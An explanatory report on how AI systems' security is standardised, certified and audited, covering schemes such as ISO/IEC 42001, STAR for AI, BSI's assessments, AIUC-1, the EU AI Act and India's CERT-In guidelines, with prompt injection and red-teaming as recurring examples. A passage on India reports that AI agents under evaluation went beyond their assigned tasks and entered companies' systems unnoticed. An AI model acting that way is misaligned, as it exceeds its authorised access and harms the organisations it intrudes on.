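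ETSI's standard doesn't mention agents either, but its provision on permissions applies to any AI system that interacts with "other systems or data sources", as agents do.

### The 2026 security agenda

In July 2026, researchers from the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which lists what the field should do next. They consulted more than 20 experts. Fourteen of them scored possible priorities at a workshop, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. "Importance" is the average expert rating, and "cost-effectiveness" weighs importance against the effort involved and how much others are already doing.

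| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | Hub for security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | Incident response plans |
| 4 | Hardware protection for data and models in use | Risk management for agents |
| 5 | Research on generating secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host |
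| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about incidents |
| 7 | Protocols for assessing and auditing companies and systems | **Security standards** |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of effects on society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management for agents | Government background checks |

(Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.)

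Security standards came seventh for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. The experts apparently considered them a fairly cheap improvement that would leave larger problems unsolved. With so few people scoring, a difference of one or two places means little. The deterrence strategy is also ranked inconsistently, first in the importance table but tenth in the heading of its own section.

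Gekker and colleagues say good standards should be practical for different kinds of organisation and tied to measurable conditions. A standard on monitoring, for example, should specify how quickly the system must detect an attack, how many false alarms are acceptable and how much activity it must cover. Standards should also cover the connections between components because, as EchoLeak illustrates, attackers can go around a strong defence in one part of a system.

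They also want standards to cover attacks that never become public. Government agencies and large companies see methods that most researchers don't, so a committee that relies on published papers will prepare for only some of the threats. They also ask for regular updates and for instructions on handling new threats the current text doesn't cover.

One project proposed in the agenda is close to the EchoLeak problem. It would create standards for monitoring a model's "working memory", which includes the conversation and any retrieved documents. The standards would define what a monitor must detect, how much delay it may cause and how to evaluate it. The agenda treats agreed AI security standards as largely absent, and its section on them doesn't discuss ETSI's standard, which was then seven months old.

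The agenda's authors disclose strong commercial interests. Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. The disclosure names four recommendations, all in the table above, that match the company's business: specifications for red-teaming, protocols for audits, public-private partnerships and more security standards. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two authors hold equity in the company. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents and could benefit from the chapter on agents.

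RAND sent the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for methods that could favour those interests. The expert scores, not the authors, determined the order. These are reasonable safeguards, and a company whose business is testing AI systems knows things that outsiders don't. But the experts chose from a list that interested parties had helped to shape. Readers can easily judge the technical advice on what makes a good standard on its merits, but the claim that red-teaming specifications are the second-best use of the field's effort needs support from people with no commercial interest in it.

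### General or detailed wording

Much of this stems from a disagreement about how specific a requirement should be. The case for general wording is that it can outlast the technology its drafters had in mind. ETSI's permissions provision works for agents because it doesn't describe a particular kind of AI. General wording also lets a hospital and a furniture factory meet the same requirement in different ways. NIST chose this approach for its risk framework, which Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe as intentionally non-prescriptive.

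The argument for detailed standards is that people need to know what to build and what to check. According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), frameworks such as NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001 don't explain where software should check an approval limit, how it should block an unsafe action, or what evidence it must keep so that someone can reconstruct a disputed action. A large company can hire specialists to work this out, but a small one may do nothing or buy whatever a salesperson recommends. Detailed standards also make it easier for buyers to compare suppliers, because each supplier has answered the same precise questions.

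Precise questions can measure the wrong thing. According to a report that Schneier recommends in *On AI Security*, benchmarks can't establish whether an AI system is secure, because security is a property of the whole system. The report also describes how software security spent 30 years moving from attack tests towards standards about how organisations work. A developer required to show that its injection filter scored highly on a fixed test could have passed and still been vulnerable to EchoLeak.

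A requirement about process can be enforceable without ensuring that the process is done well. In their audit, Madhavan and colleagues first judged the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce. After talking to the experts, they decided that a company could make it enforceable by documenting the consultation. An assessor can then confirm that a meeting took place, but not that anyone gave or followed good advice.

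A performance requirement partly avoids the choice between general and specific requirements, because it is general about methods and specific about results. For example, "No text from outside the company may cause internal data to leave it" doesn't mention filters, language models or any known attack, so it should go out of date slowly. It also identifies a boundary and a result that a tester can look for.

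The requirement still needs detailed tests, and those will go out of date. It makes sense to keep them in a separate, versioned list, as OWASP does with its checks, and to update the list far more often than the standard. For now, a buyer who wants particular tests has to name them in the contract. A company that bought an email assistant on such terms in early 2025 could have added EchoLeak to the tests that June without changing the requirement.

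## Who can check an AI system's security from outside?

A buyer can require a security test in a contract, but someone still has to run it. The developer knows the system best but also has the strongest reason to report a pass. An outside tester has less reason to do so, but must learn the system in a few days or weeks, often from documents the developer chose.

### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

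In a first-party assessment, a company checks its own product or organisation. In a second-party assessment, a customer checks a supplier, and in a third-party assessment, a body independent of both does the checking. The online shop with the refund assistant could use all three. Its engineers could attack the assistant, its purchasing staff could inspect the firm that supplies the language model, and a security company could test the finished system.

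A customer can inspect a supplier only with the supplier's agreement. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, therefore tells auditors of companies that buy AI to confirm that the companies' contracts state the audit requirements for vendors. A small business is unlikely to be able to inspect a large model developer itself. Third-party assessment is more practical for such customers because thousands of them can read the same report.

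Certification is a third party's written confirmation that something meets stated requirements. A test report is different, because it can describe what happened without deciding whether the result was good enough. Accreditation applies to the assessor. Under EU law, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain, a national accreditation body attests that an assessor meets the standards for a specific kind of assessment. (All four work for Germany's accreditation body.)

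Accreditation covers specific kinds of assessment, which matters to buyers because a firm accredited to audit management systems hasn't shown that it can test software. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products, processes and services, ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies.

The company under assessment normally pays the assessor, whichever kind of third party it hires. Accreditation requires assessors to be impartial but doesn't change this arrangement, so an assessor that fails too many clients may still lose work to a more lenient competitor. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they judge.

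### Certificates for organisations

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that a company has a working system for managing its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. These matter because an auditor who knows only conventional IT might accept a risk assessment that omits data poisoning. India has its own standard for certifiers, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*. The bureau's catalogue classes it as "indigenous", so a buyer comparing an Indian certificate with a European one should ask which standard each certifier followed.

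The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme adds security controls from its AI Controls Matrix to this kind of certificate. The matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to the audit firm Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire on how its AI service implements the controls, and the Alliance lists the answers in a public registry without an outside audit.

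The company can also submit its questionnaire answers to Valid-AI-ted, an AI tool that awards a badge for a passing score. The Cloud Security Alliance lists completeness among the tool's benchmarks. Because the tool analyses the answers and not the service, a company could presumably score well by describing a control it never installed.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, the original Level 2, launched in November 2025, had three components: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, the questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. An outsider had therefore examined the management system, but the only evidence for the detailed security controls was the company's own answers. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025) announced on the Microsoft 365 Copilot blog that Microsoft was one of the first companies to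 earn Level 2. Copilot is the assistant that had the EchoLeak flaw, which Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. None of the three components required anyone to test Copilot by sending it a hostile email.

Human auditors now have more to do at Level 2. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) treats the certification as an extension to the scope of an existing ISO certificate. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, that certificate can be for ISO/IEC 42001 or for ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard on information security.

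In separate guidance on the matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of application providers to check whether earlier assurance reports covered AI-specific risks, look for records of attacks by independent specialists, and confirm that independent audits happen at least every 12 months. Reading these attack records gives an auditor weaker evidence than carrying out an attack, but checking for them does reveal whether a company has ever let outsiders attack its system.

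### Assessments of a product

BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells certification. On 14 October 2026 it launched three AI assessments, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One prepares makers of biometric systems for assessment under EU law, and the other two are voluntary.

BSI's performance assessment for language models tests a finished application, such as a chatbot or summarising tool, with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. Testing the whole application is sensible because a safe model can become unsafe once it is connected to a payment system. But the qualities BSI can measure include correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality, and none of these shows how well the application resists attack. A shop's chatbot could answer nearly every question correctly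 and still pay a refund to an attacker who typed a malicious prompt.

The risk management assessment covers how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product. A company that passes gets a technical report, BSI's Mark of Trust and a certificate that refers to NIST's AI risk management framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Neither the framework nor the standard sets a threshold for passing, so the result must depend on BSI's judgement of what is good enough. A buyer will learn more from the technical report than from the mark, and should ask to see it.

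BSI cites a survey in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. That is a good commercial reason to buy an assessment, but it also calls for care, because a mark can raise trust in a product's security even when nobody has tested that security.

Assessors could also judge a product against ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223. But TS 104 216, the companion document on how to assess conformity, was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Until it does, two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

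### Outsiders who attack the system

An independent red team tries to break the system and reports what worked. The client and the team first agree on the targets, the time available and how much of the system the team may see, from just a chat window to the source code. For the shop, the team would try to get other customers' data and refunds that the shop forbids.

Intertek, which sells security tests, argues that independent specialists are well placed to imitate real attackers. Intertek has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is reasonable, because a system's builders tend to test the cases they already had in mind. A red team can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it, but a report of no flaws doesn't prove that the system is secure, because the team may have missed some with the access and time it had. A buyer should therefore read the agreed scope before the results.

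In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines test attacks with an audit. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI's part is to audit governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

According to Sensiba, another audit firm in the scheme, an auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must undergo testing with thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. Sensiba calls this the only certification for agents that requires both. That is a sales claim, but the evidence it lists is certainly more directly tied to the running system than a questionnaire is. Sensiba's accreditation for AIUC-1 is provisional and specific to this private scheme, and it is not accreditation by a national body.

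A test with thousands of prompts could contain only a few dozen distinct attacks, each worded in many ways. Buyers should ask how many distinct attacks the testers used, how many succeeded, and whether anyone adapted them to the agent being tested.

| Form of assurance | What the assessor examines | Main evidence | How long the result is good for | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
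| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Organisation | Interviews, documents, records | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance audits | The company manages AI risks systematically, within the certificate's scope |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company's account of its service | Published questionnaire | The date of the answers | The company has made claims that others can challenge |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Organisation and its AI security controls | Audit extending an ISO certificate | Tied to that certificate | An outsider has looked at the controls |
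| BSI performance assessment | Behaviour in ordinary use | Test results | The version tested | The application does its job under the test conditions |
| BSI risk management assessment | One product and the handling of its risks | Technical assessment | The product as assessed | BSI found the risk management good enough |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent and the controls around it | Code, logs, policies, hostile prompts | A year, with quarterly retests | The agent has faced many attacks, and an auditor has checked its controls |
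| Red-team report | Behaviour under attack | Working attacks and failed attempts | Until the system or the attackers' methods change | These testers found these flaws |

The three-year certificate is the easiest to misread. It covers how a company manages changes to its model, so the company can replace the model several times in those three years without the certifier examining any of the new ones.

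### When EU law requires an outsider

Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses it lists, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of the CV scorer would gather its evidence, check it against the Act and sign a declaration, and could then sell the system without anyone else's approval.

The Act sets stricter rules for the biometric systems on its list, such as those that recognise emotions or identify people at a distance. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an assessor appointed by a national authority. The cybersecurity standard is still in draft, so providers have no complete set of standards to apply, and self-assessment isn't yet a realistic option.

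The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and where applicable the model's capabilities and datasets. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. European accreditation bodies prefer to accredit these assessors under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, because the work involves more than auditing the management system.

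Providers may have trouble finding a notified body. BSI is running its biometric assessment as a pilot while it seeks appointment, so for now it can help clients prepare but can't issue the legal certificate. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March 2026 that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it to assess the same systems, but by mid-October DEKRA had not announced an appointment either. The rules for these systems start to apply in December 2027.

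Who can check the security of AI built into a regulated product depends on the law for that product. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if product law already requires a third party to assess the product. Jacobs and colleagues object that lawmakers decided which products need third-party assessment without considering the danger AI might add.

Medical software that informs a diagnosis can fall into the highest risk class because a mistake could kill the patient. But European medical device law doesn't require outside assessment if the software is custom-made for one particular patient and isn't implanted. The AI Act then doesn't class it as high-risk, even if it uses AI.

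The assessments also differ in depth. Several procedures that product laws allow do not require an audit of the maker's quality management system, so an assessor could examine the design of a product containing AI without checking how the maker will retrain the model or watch for attacks after the sale. A buyer therefore needs to know which procedure a notified body followed, as well as whether it assessed the product.

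### India's risk tiers

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, makes the need for an outsider depend on a risk score. Its AI Security Auditing Guidelines of 4 November 2026 cover systems that organisations in India build, buy or run, as well as foreign services that process Indian data or serve Indian users. The Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) describes the method. The organisation scores each system from one to four on eight factors, which include the possible harm, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, the scale of its effects and how easily someone could reverse them. The total places the system in one of four tiers:

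| Tier | Who assesses it, and how often | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The organisation, through a self-assessment or basic internal review | Governance and security only |
| Moderate | An auditor on CERT-In's approved list, at least yearly | All nine audit domains, from data and model risk to suppliers |
| High | An approved auditor, at least yearly | As above, plus a fuller risk and impact assessment and security testing |
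| Critical | An approved auditor, at least yearly | As above, plus continuous monitoring and a yearly red-team exercise |

*CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, an opinion piece by a cybersecurity specialist in The Quint, says audits can take place every six months where the risk warrants it. Hindustan Times adds that a system needs another audit within three months if the auditors find two or more critical problems or give an unsatisfactory opinion. Small firms get simpler treatment for low-risk systems, but not for high-risk or critical ones.

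The score measures inherent risk, so having a control doesn't automatically justify a lower tier, and missing information doesn't by itself justify a low score. This is a good rule because otherwise a company could install a filter, assume it works, and use that assumption to avoid the audit that would have tested the filter.

Some features raise the tier regardless of the total score. Suppose an Indian company runs the bug-sorting agent and gives it low scores on most factors because it reads nothing secret and affects few people. If the agent has privileged access to the production environment, or if nobody can reliably stop it or undo its actions, it still moves to a higher tier, even though an average score could easily have hidden that danger.

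The auditor has to check the organisation's rating of its system, and if the auditor's rating is higher, the higher one applies. But as The Quint points out, a system that its owner rates low may never be audited. The scheme is weakest here because it relies on owners to rate their systems honestly when a low rating saves them the cost of an audit. CERT-In could reduce this problem by reviewing a random sample of low ratings.

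Events in India that autumn suggest that the auditors should test whether companies can detect intrusions. In October CERT-In warned that AI agents under evaluation had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered Indian companies' systems. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reports that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that in one case the agents found passwords stored in plain text. According to The Quint, none of the victims had noticed the intrusions until the model developers told them. The guidelines expect organisations to report incidents within six hours, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't detected. An auditor could test detection by staging a harmless intrusion and timing the response.

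The legal force of the AI guidelines is uncertain. They use mandatory language but give no start date, penalty or legal basis. Mint reports that they bind only the auditors on CERT-In's list, and quotes an official who describes them as something for auditors to use when examining large companies. The Legal 500 is more cautious, noting that CERT-In's general audit guidelines of July 2025 state their legal authority but the AI guidelines do not. The six-hour deadline and a duty to keep logs for 180 days have a firmer legal basis because they come from CERT-In's 2022 directions.

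An Indian company could therefore ignore most of the document today without a clear penalty, unless another rule already requires it to have a security audit. Financial and telecoms regulators could make the guidelines binding in their sectors, but there might then be too few qualified auditors. CERT-In had 237 approved auditing firms in March 2026 but has not said how many are competent to assess AI. The Quint suggests accepting audits of the vendor, so that a thousand customers of one chatbot needn't each pay for a review. Each customer would still have to check the permissions and data it gives the chatbot.

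### Assessment that runs continuously

Yearly audits leave long gaps between checks on a system that may change every week. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) specifies how software can repeat much of the assessment. ETSI (2026) presents this as a way to support the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system goes on sale, but the Act doesn't mandate this method.

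The company first collects the requirements its system has to meet and turns them into measurements with thresholds. One of ETSI's worked examples, personal data leaking from a support-ticket assistant, is close to the shop's problem. The shop might have a program scan each reply for names, addresses and order numbers that don't belong to the logged-in customer, and set the threshold at zero. Another program could look for refunds that reached the payment system without the gate's approval.

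The software gathers evidence such as logs, model parameters and samples of data, compares the measurements with the thresholds, and reports any requirement the system fails to meet. The system's conformity status changes to reflect the results. Staff then correct the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked. In a traditional audit, people gather the evidence through interviews, observation and documents over a set period, and return later to check the repairs.

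ETSI describes continuous auditing as typically running in real time or close to it, but each assessment cycle starts with a trigger. Some triggers are planned, such as a scheduled date or a system update. Others respond to events, including a marked change in the incoming data, a drop in performance or a security anomaly. A buyer should ask for the list of triggers and check that it includes changes by the model supplier.

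A significant change also means reconsidering what to measure. If the shop let its assistant change delivery addresses, for example, the existing programs would still check only refunds and replies, and would not detect an attacker redirecting other people's parcels. ETSI therefore has the people who rely on the assessment approve the method at the start, and again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements.

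A provider can use the results to assess itself or give an outside assessor access to them. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certifier's software could renew or revoke as new evidence arrives. The provider would be liable for supplying honest evidence, and the certifier for judging it correctly. A living certificate would fix the main weakness of a three-year certificate, but the certifier would depend heavily on data that the provider collects and sends.

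The measurements also cover only what somebody anticipated. A program that searches replies for addresses will miss one that the assistant has hidden inside a web link. An outside assessor would still need to attack the system occasionally, preferably without warning. The shop's certifier could open an ordinary customer account, ask for several refunds that the policy forbids, and check that every attempt appears in the evidence the shop sends.

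## Does external assurance make systems more secure?

An outside assessor can improve security by finding faults that the builders missed. The prospect of an assessment can also make builders fix faults beforehand, so an assessment that finds nothing may still have improved security. A certificate can also help buyers tell secure products from insecure ones, which rewards companies for spending money on security. A scheme can provide one of these benefits without the others. For example, one well-known scheme for websites may have made every applicant fix something and still misled buyers.

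### Why buyers struggle to reward security

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose a secure email assistant costs €30 per user to provide and is worth €40 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs €10 and is worth €16. If half the assistants on sale are secure but buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay about the average value, €28. Sellers of secure assistants lose €2 per user at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only insecure assistants remain and pay no more than €16.

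A certificate could solve this problem. A secure seller could charge up to €40 with one, so it would pay up to €10 per user to get it. But an insecure seller would gain more from it, because its profit would rise from €6 to €30 per user. If the certificate is easy to get, insecure sellers may be the most eager to apply, which economists call adverse selection.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, works out when a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence. By Bayes' rule:

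P(secure | certified) = P(certified | secure) × P(secure) ÷ P(certified)

The result is higher than P(secure), the buyer's estimate before seeing the certificate, only if P(certified | secure) is greater than P(certified). Since P(certified) is an average across secure and insecure products, the condition becomes:

P(certified | secure) > P(certified | insecure)

Secure products must get the certificate more often than insecure ones. An assessor can make many mistakes and still meet this condition.

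### Web seals that went to the wrong sites

Edelman tested the condition on privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. His data on about half a million popular sites came from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked how sites behaved. Its software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

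| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal (0.38 against 0.17 per cent), so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and type. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

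BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members did better. But only three members were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate suggested that members did worse.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also marked sites down for sending too much email or bundling adware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict, so some of the 50 sites may have followed all of TRUSTe's rules. In those cases the assessors may have applied the rules correctly, but that didn't help visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour.

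TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. Both accounts could be true. If dubious sites were the most eager to get a seal, TRUSTe could have improved every one of them and still had members that were less trustworthy than average. Edelman didn't observe sites before and after certification, so his figures can't show that the seal made any site less trustworthy, but they do show that buyers can't assume a certified site is more trustworthy than an uncertified one.

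In theory, buyers should learn to ignore such a seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests this may not happen if some buyers are naive or are slow to revise their opinion of a scheme that began with a good reputation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.

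### Cyber Essentials and its careful customers

Firms certified under Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, do better than others, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The scheme covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. At the standard level, a firm assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. The Plus level adds independent testing.

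Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites an official figure that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer insurance claims than others with the same policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts the figure at 92 per cent, which comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. The UK government has cited the 92 per cent figure as "proving it works".

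A lower claim rate among certified firms doesn't prove that certification makes them more secure. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms and careless ones make ten. If 90 per cent of certified firms are careful but only 10 per cent of the others are, certified firms will make 1.9 claims per 100 and the others 9.1. Certified firms would then make 79 per cent fewer claims even if certification prevented none. However, this requires a rather extreme division between the two groups, so the scheme probably does prevent some claims.

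The government's evaluation couldn't determine how much certification improves security. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It weighted the second group to resemble the first in size and location, but couldn't match them in other ways, such as how careful they had been beforehand. The evaluation relied mainly on respondents' opinions and didn't try to count successful attacks, partly because firms may not disclose them.

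Certificate holders believed they would largely have adopted the controls anyway, with average ratings from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. These ratings suggest that certification changed little, though people are poor judges of what they would have done. Certification did find a fault at one large business, which told Pye Tait Consulting that the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 end-of-life machines that nobody was monitoring.

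Firms' reasons for joining also suggest that certificate holders aren't simply the most careful firms. Just over half joined mainly because a contract or customer required it, while 16 per cent mainly wanted better security. Requiring certification can therefore produce better evidence of its effect than letting firms volunteer. The NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80 per cent after the wealth manager St. James's Place required certification across its network of partner firms. The partners didn't choose to join, so the fall can't be due to careful firms volunteering. But there was no comparison group, so it could be due to other factors, such as new software or an unusually bad year beforehand.

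The evidence for the controls themselves is stronger. Pye Tait Consulting cites an analysis in which the five controls mitigated 99 per cent of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully mitigated 69 per cent of 137 vulnerabilities and partly mitigated another 29 per cent. But a firm can install all five without buying a certificate, so these studies don't measure what an assessor adds.

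### What certified products reveal

Common Criteria, the international scheme based on ISO/IEC 15408, certifies products such as routers and operating systems. It is much more demanding than Cyber Essentials. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates. The researchers' software matched certified products to a US database of known vulnerabilities, and 89 per cent of the matches they checked by hand were correct. They left out smartcards, because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database, and found vulnerabilities in 362 other products. About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified.

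The evaluations may still have been useful. Flaws that evaluators find and vendors fix before release don't get added to public databases, so the study couldn't count them. But some cases are hard to excuse. One vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was first certified.

Janovsky and colleagues also examined whether products that underwent stricter evaluation were more secure, using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A product's assurance level had almost no correlation with its number of known vulnerabilities (−0.02). The correlation with the average severity of those vulnerabilities was −0.28, so products certified at higher levels tended to have less serious vulnerabilities.

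Stricter evaluation may have caused this by catching the worst mistakes. But vendors choose which level to seek, and those that pay for a high level may also employ better engineers. The study includes no uncertified products of the same kind for comparison, so it can't show whether certification at any level made products more secure.

### The evidence for AI

The evidence on AI assurance is much thinner. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed and tried out a prototype process for outside assessors. The assessor identifies who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, interviews them and collects material such as data, code and models. The assessor then uses a grid of good practices to rate both the process of building the system and the quality of the result. The final report gives one of four overall grades, the lowest of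 which means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

The researchers tried the process on two systems: a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned, and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed 11 people involved with the systems and asked six experts for their opinion of the process.

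The interviews uncovered real problems. The document tool existed partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and a designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool couldn't find out what effect it had on the people who needed housing. An outsider with a good list of questions can learn things that are useful to an organisation.

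But none of the reported problems was a security flaw, and Kim and colleagues didn't examine the systems' data, performance or documentation. They ran both trials themselves, and nobody tracked whether the organisations improved afterwards. They describe their evidence as exploratory. Their funders included a research centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance.

A comparison of certified and uncertified AI systems would be more useful, but probably none exists yet. Kim and colleagues mention none in their review of earlier work, and certification schemes that test AI products by attacking them are barely a year old. For now, the case that certification makes AI applications more secure rests on reasoning and mixed evidence from other products.

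Researchers could run a fair test of external assurance relatively quickly. They might recruit 200 companies that want an assessment, choose half by lottery to have it now, and make the others wait a year. An independent team that didn't know which companies were in which group could then attack all 200 companies' AI assistants with the same effort. The lottery would stop careful companies from choosing their own group, and the attacks would let researchers compare the groups without waiting for rare breaches.

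### When the client pays

The most common objection to certification is that the company being assessed pays the assessor. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) draws on experience in a Common Criteria laboratory and on earlier work by security economists, who argue that certification can become "security theatre" when vendors choose and pay their laboratories. The pressure to please the vendor is probably greatest where the laboratory has the most discretion. It can't easily skip a test that the rules prescribe, but it can decide how long to look for unknown flaws.

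Edelman describes how weak incentives can make a certifier lenient. TRUSTe earned a fee for approving a site and nothing for rejecting one. It revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it decided that none of 3,416 complaints required a member to change anything.

Accreditation is the usual way to check assessors, and it helps keep out incompetent ones. Under Common Criteria, a national body also reviews the laboratory's work. Even so, Patel recounts that researchers defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in the case and attaching a paperclip to a communication line inside. Supervisors can confirm that an assessor followed the method, but this adds little if the method doesn't lead assessors to try such attacks.

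Liability would address the incentive more directly. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, so it could largely ignore its own mistakes. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable for their worst errors if the certifiers fall below a reasonable standard of care. For an AI application, an assessor might be liable for skipping an attack on the agreed list, but not for missing a prompt injection invented after the assessment.

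This would make certificates more expensive and probably rarer. BBBOnLine, which had a more careful process, developed a backlog and issued only 631 certificates before closing to new applicants. Buyers would still benefit more from a few reliable certificates for high-risk systems than from thousands of doubtful ones.

### A verdict on one version

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University explains that the vendor writes the security claims that the laboratory checks (Zorz, 2026, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*). "Certified" therefore means that the product met those claims, within the scope the vendor defined.

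The time limit gives customers an awkward choice when the vendor releases a security patch. Patel points out that they can install the patch and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. Customers of an AI application could face this choice every week.

Systems can be retested after significant changes, and several AI schemes now require regular or continuous checks. Patel also proposes a command that lets a device report whether it is still in its certified configuration. The online shop's check on its model version could serve the same purpose for an AI application if it also covered the system prompt and permissions and reported the result to customers. Customers would then know when the certificate no longer described what they were using, though not whether the change was harmful.

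Even an unchanged product can become less secure as attacks get easier. *After Cheap Discovery (2026)* explains that a Common Criteria certificate can cover a product with known, unfixed flaws if the evaluators judge that exploiting them would take a more capable attacker than the certificate assumes. Certifiers revisit this judgement when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks get easier. That can now happen quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Certifiers should therefore treat a large improvement in attack tools as a reason to retest, even if the product hasn't changed.

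### Documents and behaviour

Critics also say that assessors mostly read documents, which is a fair complaint about many management-system audits. In a Pye Tait Consulting survey, 42 per cent of the 53 organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and ISO/IEC 27001 lets organisations choose their controls, but a buyer might reasonably have expected more of them to meet all five.

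The complaint is less fair to product evaluations. Patel describes a laboratory test in which the vendor's document lists twelve sets of encryption methods, but the evaluator connects to the device and finds nine, a discrepancy that reading the document alone would not reveal. The same laboratories do much less to find unknown flaws. In many evaluations, they search public sources for known vulnerabilities and try the resulting attacks, assuming an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment.

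AI makes testing behaviour harder because, as Patel notes, nobody can list everything a learned model does and check each item. Deeper access would help, because an assessor who can see the system prompt, permissions and logs can direct attacks at the weakest points instead of guessing where they are through a chat window. The prototype's lowest grade is also worth copying because it lets an assessor report inadequate access instead of passing a system based only on its documentation.

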